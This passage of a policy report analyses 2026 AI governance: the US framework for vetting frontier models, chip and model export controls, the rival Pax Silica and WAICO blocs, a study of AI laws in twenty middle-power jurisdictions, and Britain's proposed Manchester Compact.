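While the administration recruited countries for its pro-growth statement, it also became more involved in the release of American models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities far better than its predecessors. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Trump was due to sign an order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security.

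He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

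Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't specify what officials should evaluate during the 30 days, beyond whether the model qualifies as covered. The order also gives only a consultative role to NIST, the standards agency whose AI centre already had testing agreements with the main developers.

Events soon made the word "voluntary" doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 temporarily. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner describes this sequence and argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system,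 although no single step created one. His October article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), again describes licensing as existing in practice.

Conner works for a think tank close to the Democrats and is openly hostile to Trump, but people on the right agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, had already called the order a de facto and involuntary licensing regime in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

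Another article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a basis in statute, and the order cites no statute. But the government does not need a permit system if it can threaten export controls, which do have a statutory basis. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a launch will usually wait two weeks rather than sue. Conner's description is therefore a fair account of how companies behaved in the summer of 2026. It is less certain that the arrangement will last, because it rests on one forced withdrawal and one restricted launch, and a later administration could drop it without repealing anything.

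The Trump administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On the most capable models, American practice is now closer to the EU's safety duties than Washington's speeches suggest, since both the US and the EU want to know what a model can do at about the time it comes out. But secrecy limits how much this change can contribute to convergence, because other countries cannot copy a framework they have not seen, and developers cannot use it to show a European regulator that a model is safe.

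The American framework could push American and EU rules apart. Conner asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If the American framework forbids that access, the two sets of rules would be incompatible for any model sold in Europe.

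## Whether countries' rules follow the chips and models they depend on

A country's *technology stack* is the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications that its AI runs on. Most countries import nearly all of it. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else, according to Tanner and colleagues. The stack hypothesis is that countries that build on American or Chinese technology end up with the rules of the country that supplies it. If so, purchasing decisions could split the world into blocs even if no parliament chose a side.

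The hypothesis is hard to test because the United States has no national AI law to copy. "American rules" has to mean what the US government promotes abroad, which is light regulation of everyday uses plus security conditions on advanced chips and models. A country that has not written an AI law therefore appears to follow American rules. Chinese rules are easier to recognise because few other governments control the content of AI systems so closely.

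### How a supplier's rules could reach its customers

The United States can influence another country's AI rules most directly by attaching conditions to export licences, because it can block shipments of advanced chips until the buyer accepts its terms. Kazakhstan launched its first national supercomputer late because it had to wait for an American licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. Good evidence that licences shape AI rules would be a licence that names a law, or a government that changed its AI law between ordering chips and receiving them. The known conditions mostly concern security, such as who may use a data centre, and a country can accept them and still regulate hiring software however it likes. Sometimes the United States eases restrictions in return for something unrelated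 to AI. By July 2026 it had relaxed chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after that country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline listed beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

Technical standards work more slowly. Engineers follow the specifications of the equipment they install, and regulators may later write those specifications into law because local systems already meet them. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Chinese firms helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries adopted, and that China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving. But all the major car-making powers backed the driving rules, so Chinese drafting produced a common standard rather than a bloc. To show that standards create blocs, researchers would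 have to find countries with Chinese equipment adopting Chinese-drafted standards while similar countries with other suppliers refused them. AI may soon provide a case, since in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models.

A model's behavior abroad can also reflect some of its home country's rules. Chinese developers have to satisfy Chinese law on content, and a foreign official who asks one of their models about something else may also get Beijing's view of Taiwan. Capelouto mentions testers who found this problem in an assistant for semiconductor policy that ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek. But Samm Sacks, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, points out that some Chinese models answer questions abroad that they might not answer inside China,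 and that users of open-weight models can change the restrictions. Researchers could measure the effect by putting the same questions to a Chinese model, a local adaptation of it and an American rival. A large difference would show only that a country had imported Chinese answers, since its government might have no rule requiring them.

Countries' rules may match the chips and models they use because of political alignment, even if the technology has no influence on the rules. A government that wants American protection may buy American chips and also keep its regulation light to please Washington. Switching to other chips would not change its rules, but the match could be mistaken for evidence that rules follow technology. The most useful cases for separating the two explanations are countries whose suppliers and allies differ, and countries that changed supplier while their alliances stayed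 the same.

### The American offer

The American government has adopted something like the stack hypothesis as policy. The July 2025 executive order that proposed spreading American standards along with American technology also set up an export programme. The programme aims to promote "full-stack American AI technology packages", as quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025), which give a foreign buyer everything from chips to applications in one deal. A country that buys the whole package has less reason to mix suppliers. In December 2025 the government was still collecting companies' views on how the programme should work.

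Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains, began that month with seven members: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026 and the Philippines in April. Ten more members, including the EU, joined in June, bringing the total to 24, and Italy became the 25th in July. The founding declaration is non-binding. Members get access to shared investment projects. The Philippines, for example, is setting aside a 4,000-acre industrial zone, according to the Asia Society (2026). An American fund expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would speed chips and minerals through customs, starting in Panama, according to Tanner and colleagues.

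None of this requires a member to have a particular AI law. According to Brussels Report (2026), an American official told the *Financial Times* that the group would shape an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact and promote "innovation sovereignty". India went further than most members by signing a bilateral addendum. The American undersecretary of state Jacob Helberg said that in it both countries "pledge to adopt and mainstream" regulation that advances innovation and investment (Lokmat Times). This pledge is stronger than the "support" that the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement expressed, but it doesn't identify any law that India must pass, repeal or avoid.

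### The Chinese offer

China's main attraction is models that anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked in the top three on one index of AI performance and costs much less to run than the leading American models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The British government's "Open Frontier" scenario depends on such models.

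Their popularity is hard to measure. Chatham House cites nearly one billion cumulative downloads for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, published the same month, gives more than three billion in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. The two Qwen figures can't be measuring the same thing. Downloads are also a poor measure of dependence, since an engineer can download a model many times without using it and a government can run a national service on a single copy.

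Open weights do not end a country's dependence on American hardware either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte of memory, the model needs 2.8 terabytes before it processes any requests. Nvidia's H200, the American chip in both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers, has 141 gigabytes, so a country would need at least 20 of them to run one copy. Compression can halve that number. A government that hosts the best Chinese model will often do so on American chips, and it is unclear under the hypothesis whether its rules should then follow China's or America's.

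China has also long gained influence by building infrastructure. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network, for instance, with loans from the Chinese state. Capelouto calls the newer approach "token diplomacy", in which China supplies the output of AI models where it once supplied ports and railways. A State Department spokesperson criticised such partnerships in terms that match the stack hypothesis, telling Capelouto that they give way to dependency and to "substandard Chinese technical standards".

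China's offer has an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any state can join. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July, and there were 38 members by mid-August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a decision-making Council, a Secretariat and three priorities: providing training and technology to developing countries, matching suppliers with buyers, and supporting the UN.

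Xi Jinping has promised that WAICO will help align rules and technical standards, but its founding principles include respect for national sovereignty, which favours letting each country set its own rules. In a paper sent to a UN meeting in July, China said that every country may choose its own path in digital technology. Read literally, that would allow a member to copy the EU's AI Act. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The organisation has also barely started. China became the first member to ratify the agreement in early November, its foreign ministry said in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

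### Comparing members' technology with their laws

The membership lists of Pax Silica and WAICO are a rough guide to political alignment. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 of the 24 members that Pax Silica had in June. The other three are Chile, El Salvador and Panama. SESEC lists 37 of WAICO's 38 members.

| Membership | Number of countries | Examples |
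|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | 23 (plus the EU as an institution) | Japan, India, Germany, Qatar, Argentina |
| WAICO only | 37 | Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Serbia |
| Both | 1 | Kazakhstan |
| Neither | 132 | Canada, Mexico, Switzerland |

The last row counts UN member states, and the count falls to about 110 if the EU's signature covers all 27 of its members. Either way, most countries have not joined anything. Those that have are sharply divided. Apart from the United States and China, 23 countries belong to Pax Silica and 37 to WAICO. If they had joined at random, you would expect four or five to be in both. South-East Asia is split too, with seven countries in WAICO and only Singapore and the Philippines in Pax Silica.

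This is evidence that countries sort themselves politically, but it doesn't show whether their AI laws sort the same way. The next table lists the laws of nine jurisdictions alongside the technology they mainly use.

| Jurisdiction | Group | Main AI technology | AI law | What the hypothesis predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Pax Silica | American chips and cloud | The AI Act | No |
| South Korea | Pax Silica | American AI chips, Korean memory chips and some Korean models | Some EU concepts, without heavy checks before launch | Partly |
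| Britain | Pax Silica | American chips and cloud | Light | Yes |
| Japan | Pax Silica | American chips and cloud | Light | Yes |
| Australia | Pax Silica | American chips and cloud | Light | Yes |
| Singapore | Pax Silica | American chips, some Chinese models | Voluntary frameworks and sector rules | Yes for chips, no for models |
| Kazakhstan | Both | American chips, models built on Meta's, some Chinese technology | A general law that sorts systems by risk, as the EU's does | No |
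| Brazil | WAICO | American chips and cloud | A draft partly on the EU model | No |
| Canada | Neither | American chips and cloud | No general law, after an EU-style bill lapsed | Yes |

Four of the nine fit the pattern, three don't and two are mixed. That count matters less than the fact that all nine rely heavily on American chips (third column). Their laws range from the EU's AI Act to almost nothing, so reliance on those chips cannot explain the differences between them. The four that fit are therefore weak support. Britain and Japan also had economic reasons of their own to regulate lightly, and Canada had been drafting a law like the EU's.

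These nine jurisdictions are a very small sample, and not a random one, since their laws and suppliers are fairly well documented. The largest gap is that none of them depends mainly on Chinese AI, so the table cannot show whether using Chinese technology leads countries to adopt Chinese rules. Testing that would require data on the laws and suppliers of countries such as Laos, Pakistan and Ethiopia, preferably from before and after a large Chinese contract.

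Kazakhstan is the most informative case because it has joined both the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO. Its AI law came into force on 18 January 2026, five months before it joined Pax Silica and six before it signed up to WAICO, so neither membership can have caused the law. Its two flagship Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published, and Google has agreed to run a cloud site in Astana. China supplies parts of several other layers of the stack. If the stack hypothesis is right, Kazakhstan should start amending its law towards light American-style regulation as its American data centres open. If it adds Chinese-style content controls instead, political alignment or domestic politics would be the better explanation.

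### Evidence from Chinese surveillance and telecoms exports

Other countries have used Chinese cameras and networks for much longer than Chinese language models, so researchers have had time to look for effects. Steven Feldstein, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. About half of the advanced democracies in the study used AI surveillance systems, so a country can buy this equipment, from China or anyone else, without becoming an autocracy.

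*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. The quality of their institutions tended to decline at the same time. The paper did not find the same bias in AI imports from the United States. This is the best evidence that Chinese technology and Chinese-style government go together, but the timing suggests that demand comes first. A government facing protests looks for cameras to watch its citizens, and China sells good ones. The cameras may then help it repress people more effectively, which is serious but different from acquiring Chinese rules that it did not want.

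Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz reach a compatible view in *The Beijing Effect* (2021), a study of how China influences data rules abroad by supplying digital infrastructure. They reject the idea that China simply exports its system of government along with its equipment, and attribute much of the effect to what host governments want.

Open-weight models probably give their supplier less influence than cameras and networks do. A surveillance system usually needs the supplier's engineers for years, whereas a foreign ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model needs no further help from China. A country can also replace a model in weeks, which it cannot do with a fibre network. Tanzania's experience suggests that even a network does not tie a country to its supplier's AI. The head of its ICT Commission, Nkundwe Mwasaga, told Capelouto that America "leads the pack" in AI, and he is developing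 a national model that local start-ups can build with American or Chinese technology. Cameroon, a founding member of WAICO, is testing a small model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

### Export controls on models and chips in 2026

For most of the period these studies cover, a country could assume it would keep what it had bought. American and Chinese export controls have made that assumption less safe.

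The order of 12 June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off every foreign user until Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. According to Capelouto, the withdrawal massively disrupted the foreign companies and governments that were using them. None of these users had broken a rule, and a stricter or lighter AI law at home would not have helped them.

The order took effect just before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France on 15 June. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). At the meeting, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules, and Canada agreed. This version of the stack hypothesis seems the most likely to work. If access to the best models depended on trust,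 a government might well accept American rules on securing data centres, reporting misuse and keeping Chinese users out. Those rules would concern frontier models, and the partners could still disagree about facial recognition and copyright.

Control over chips gives more leverage than control over models. The United States has blocked sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Ganglani (2026) reports in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that data centre operators will also need a licence to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The department says it wants to stop Chinese companies from getting round the existing controls by renting American chips in third countries.

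Of the countries the new rule covers, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, and Thailand is on neither list. Joining the American group did not exempt Singapore. The rule seems to be based on the routes chips might take to China, not on the loyalties of the countries along them. This would discourage a government that had hoped to secure its supply of chips by signing the Pax Silica declaration.

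The rule on Chinese clients also comes closer than any other in this area to creating a legal basis for blocs. A data centre in Malaysia can still comply with both American and Chinese law by turning away large Chinese customers or getting a licence to serve them. If Beijing made it illegal to turn those customers away, the two sets of rules would be incompatible, and operators in third countries would have to choose which to follow.

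China has begun to restrict exports of its own AI technology. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. The October 2026 draft controls on 23 AI technologies are milder than those talks suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

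The exemption matters for the stack hypothesis because China cannot recall an open-weight model that a foreign government has already downloaded, so that government is free to ignore China's wishes. A government that uses a Chinese model over the internet can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did. If China moved further from downloads to online access, it would gain influence over its users' rules, but those users would have less reason to prefer its models to American ones.

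### Whether controls harden blocs or push countries to diversify

On one reading, controls force countries to choose sides. The strongest evidence is a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters in August 2026, to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. In the version The Jerusalem Post published, American officials warn that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations, and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft does not mention China, but an official told Reuters that a country could not have it both ways. If Washington tied chip licences to such a demand, most governments would find it hard to refuse, because China cannot yet offer an equal supply.

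On the other reading, a country that has seen Washington switch off a model will want a second supplier. Cameron Kerry, a former American official now at Brookings, made this argument in a 1 July 2026 article titled *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes to export American AI*. Capelouto likewise thinks that the June controls strengthened an existing wish for independence from the United States, and that China benefits from this.

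Kerry's argument is plausible, but it appeared on the day the embargo ended, too early for anyone to have measured lost sales. WAICO's growth is weak evidence for it. Twenty-nine countries signed two weeks after the embargo, but China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and governments rarely decide to join an international body in two weeks. A fair test would compare new government contracts for American models before and after June 2026 in countries that lost access and had a realistic alternative.

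Many governments also can't afford to diversify. Emrys Schoemaker of the Graduate Institute in Geneva favours a third option, in which countries pool their computing power and buy AI together. African states set up a joint AI council in November 2025 to do this, but Schoemaker concedes that the $60 billion Africa AI Fund behind it is "far more announced than disbursed".

The two readings conflict less if chips and models are considered separately. Models are easy to replace. When the United States withholds one, a foreign government can download a Chinese model of nearly the same quality, so controls on models mostly encourage countries to diversify. Advanced chips have few substitutes, so controls on them can keep a country aligned with the United States even if it resents them. A likely result is that many countries run American and Chinese models on American chips, following American security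 conditions for the hardware and their own varied AI laws for nearly everything else.

This could change if Chinese chips improve enough to compete, or if frontier models get so far ahead of open-weight ones that countries cannot do without them. Either would give each supplier customers who could not switch to another, which would make blocs more likely.

Kazakhstan is the best indication so far of how hard Washington is prepared to push. According to RUSI, it was still in both groups in late October 2026, more than two months after Reuters revealed the draft letter. On 2 October a Kazakh telecoms company signed an initial agreement for a data centre with the local arm of Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The data centre is part of a planned $10 billion project with 100,000 advanced chips. Washington may be less patient with other countries, since most lack the critical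 minerals it wants from Kazakhstan. But if the project goes ahead while Kazakhstan stays in WAICO, other governments will have reason to doubt that they must choose.

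## Middle powers choosing between strict and light rules

A *middle power* is a country, such as South Korea, Japan, Brazil, India, Canada or Britain, that has enough market size, talent or diplomatic influence to affect whether AI rules converge or split. The term excludes the United States, China and the EU institutions. Drezner's typology implies that middle powers largely decide whether the rest of the world splits into camps when the great powers disagree.

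If most middle powers adopted compatible duties, such as the same safety tests and the same deadline for reporting serious incidents, developers would face one set of demands across much of the world market, even without American or Chinese government help. This would fall short of a shared baseline, but it would make one easier to adopt, since American and Chinese companies that sell abroad would already be meeting those demands. If middle powers instead aligned with American, European or Chinese rules, the division into blocs would deepen. If each wrote its own rules, requirements would continue to vary from country to country.

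### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what these governments have done. It counts a jurisdiction as an AI middle power if no company based there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall below that threshold. The study covers Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Britain and the EU. The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and partly by the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from the results.

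Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, researchers searched statutes, guidelines, strategies and bills, and found 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI. They extracted every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who has the duty, whether it is binding, and the consequences of ignoring it. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, which most trackers of AI law do not do. The resulting dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. A language model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

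The twenty agree quite closely on what to regulate. Eleven have provisions on all four subjects, and only South Africa has none. They also agree on who should regulate, since most have given the job to ministries and existing supervisors of banks, data or online content. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the data existed before they became involved with AI.

They agree much less on making any of it compulsory. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and more than half of those come from the EU (26) and Brazil (18). Ten of the twenty have no binding provisions of their own, although the EU's AI Act binds two of them, France and Germany.

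Duties on the companies that build models are the rarest. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to a model's developer. One is in the AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's framework act. (The study's abstract puts the number outside the EU at zero, which contradicts its findings on Article 30.) Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires developers to report serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

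The number of provisions is a poor guide to how much they demand, as five of the jurisdictions show.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions on general-purpose AI | In binding law | Any binding duty on model developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 44 | 12 | No |
| UAE | 32 | 2 | No |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | No |
| India | 20 | 1 | No |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | Yes |

The study counts the UAE among the ten countries without binding provisions, apparently because the two it has come from a financial free zone in Dubai.

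The study's categories come partly from the AI Act, so the EU was always likely to score well. The study also leaves out defence and most laws that regulate AI in general without addressing the risks of general-purpose models, so a country with strict rules on hiring software could appear to have almost no AI rules. It is therefore better evidence about rules for frontier models than about rules for everyday uses. It also records what the texts require, which can differ from what companies do.

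Even governments that mean the same thing can write incompatible definitions. Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI or some part of it, such as generative AI. Fifteen of these cover a model if it fits a verbal description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable threshold, the amount of computation used in training, and they set it at different levels. Two governments can reconcile different thresholds by agreeing to use one of them, but it is much less clear what they would have to change to reconcile different descriptions.

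### South Korea and Japan

Among middle powers, South Korea has the law on frontier models most like the EU's. Its framework act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop or deploy AI to assess and manage the risks, with additional duties for the most capable models. A presidential decree fills in the details.

The resemblance is weaker on enforcement. The act caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. According to Taiwan News, companies also get a grace period of at least a year before penalties apply, and the government was evidently careful not to burden domestic industry. Neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. South Korea's only provision on reporting is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for operators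 of high-performance AI that might fill part of this gap, so if anything the rules are becoming slightly stricter.

Japan chose to promote AI. Its 2025 act on AI research and use asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harm and give advice, but contains no fines. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese law that applies to general-purpose models. As written, Japan's rules are close to the light regulation that Washington recommends.

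Japan's approach may be stricter in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert cited the government's guidance on screening telecoms suppliers for security, which did not name the supplier everyone knew it was aimed at. Japan has also tightened its rules for government purchases of AI. Under a 2026 guideline, companies that sell generative AI to the government must complete check sheets, pass a verification step before release and repeat that step after a major update to the model. This kind of pressure presumably works best on firms that need a ministry's goodwill, and less well on a California developer with few Japanese government contracts.

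Taiwan News describes a collective action problem among the region's advanced democracies. Each could regulate AI strictly on its own, but keeps its rules light because it hopes to become the world's third AI power and doesn't want to fall behind the others. Taiwan's basic act of January 2026 consists mostly of principles. If this explanation is right, these governments might accept stricter rules if their neighbours adopted them at the same time.

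### Brazil, India, Canada and the UAE

Brazil could become the EU's most important follower, but its AI bill is not yet law. Sources disagree about whether it has passed because the Senate approved it in December 2024 but the Chamber of Deputies has not. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote in June because he wanted an understanding with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate for another vote. By July the vote had slipped until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October 2026, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) still listed the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals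 attached.

Brazil's 18 existing binding provisions come from criminal law, the courts and the electoral authority. One resolution requires courts to report serious problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours. It is one of only three provisions in the study that state both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it. But it governs judges and clerks, and places no obligation on developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

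Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have similar bills. These and Brazil's are the only texts outside the EU that would legally require developers to assess risks, test models and report incidents. If all four passed, these countries would be following the EU on frontier models. Chile's is the least likely to pass. Two experts in Chile told Schwab and colleagues that academics, companies and civil society all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and that the administration in office since March 2026 has not pushed it forward. One expert described the text as closely modelled on the AI Act.

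Some of the strictest drafts come from countries with small AI industries. The study suggests that countries may write less ambitious rules as their industries grow, but twenty cases are too few to test this, and South Korea, which has both a large industry and a binding law, does not fit the pattern.

India has kept its rules for models voluntary. Its 2025 AI Governance Guidelines recommend that a human approve critical actions before an AI system takes them autonomously. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for reporting, to encourage companies to be honest. The only binding rules the study found in India are those for online platforms from February 2026, which require labels on AI-generated content and shorten the deadlines for removing illegal material. India is therefore close to the United States on frontier models, and it endorsed the US preference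 for pro-innovation regulation when it joined Pax Silica. It is closer to the EU and China on synthetic content, and content is the only area where it has become stricter since 2025.

Canada has moved away from the EU's approach. After its AI bill lapsed in January 2025, the new AI minister hinted at another one on trust and privacy, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). In its 2026 national strategy, the government instead put its effort into a larger safety institute. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to turn research into business. Canada has a voluntary code for developers, but the expert gave it little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Canada's approach is close to Britain's, in which the state learns to test models and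 companies take part voluntarily.

The UAE has borrowed less from any of the three powers. Its ministries publish non-binding principles, which include ten of the study's 24 prohibitions on what AI systems can do, as opposed to how people use them. Some of these prohibitions concern AI that hurts or deceives humans on its own initiative. The central bank's rules have the most force. Its 2026 guidance on AI is formally advisory, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. The UAE may keep its national rules light to attract investment and American chips, though the study does not examine motives. This approach may be about to change, as in June 2026 the country created a federal authority for AI and data, one of very few AI-specific bodies anywhere with enforcement powers.

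Many of the rules in these six countries differ from what you would expect based on the great power each leans towards. Several have legislated first on domestic concerns, such as deepfakes or election material, which produces an unintended patchwork of rules.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain has no dedicated AI law either. Its twelve binding provisions on AI come from two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but it has no statutory powers and examines only what companies choose to submit.

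AI was not among Andy Burnham's priorities when he was about to become prime minister in the summer of 2026, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. Parliament pressed him on it in September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law does not target the people who create and shape AI systems. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Sobel was also behind a proposed ban on superintelligence, which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support. The government declined (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

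On 23 September Burnham promised to champion global AI rules when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Two weeks later his government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

The proposal became more definite on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

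1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves science, medicine and the public good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

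The second and third guardrails are almost exactly what the twenty-jurisdiction study found missing. If the G20 turned them into duties with thresholds, deadlines and inspectors, its members, including the United States and China, would share a baseline. That is a lot to expect from a group that works by consensus and whose ministers endorsed the Carolina Principles only three months earlier. The easiest text to agree on would repeat that humans must stay in control and leave out how anyone would check. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in mid-December. If they specify a test and a failing score, that would be an encouraging early sign that Britain wants text that can be checked.

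Britain means to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A reasonable argument for that order is that a strict British law could lead developers to launch late in Britain, as some have in the EU, and Britain would face those delays for a rule that mostly benefits others.

However, a government is in a weak position when it asks others to adopt duties it has not adopted itself, and a working British law would give them something to copy. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close the gaps in their own laws before they agree on anything internationally. The obvious gap in Britain is the AI Security Institute's lack of powers. Parliament could give it the right to test any frontier model on sale in Britain and to act on the results. Developers that already submit their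 models would have little new work to do, so there is less reason to fear driving them away than there would be with a broad AI law.

### The case for regional coalitions

Smaller groups might agree on AI rules if the G20 cannot. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* (September 2026) argues that superpower rivalry has stalled global rules, while regional groups such as ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, are moving fast enough for their rules to take hold. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House argued at the New Delhi summit that universal consensus was out of reach, but that coalitions could agree on the issues that mattered most to them and poorer members might pool their computing power.

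A coalition can have power that its members lack, but only if their rules are compatible. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $200 million in each of five countries, and a safety duty would cost it $500 million a year. If one country imposes the duty, the developer does better by leaving. If all five impose the same duty, and one set of tests satisfies them all, the developer would lose $1 billion a year by leaving, so it complies. But if the five impose different duties that each cost $500 million, each duty costs more than the developer earns in that country, and it again does better by leaving.

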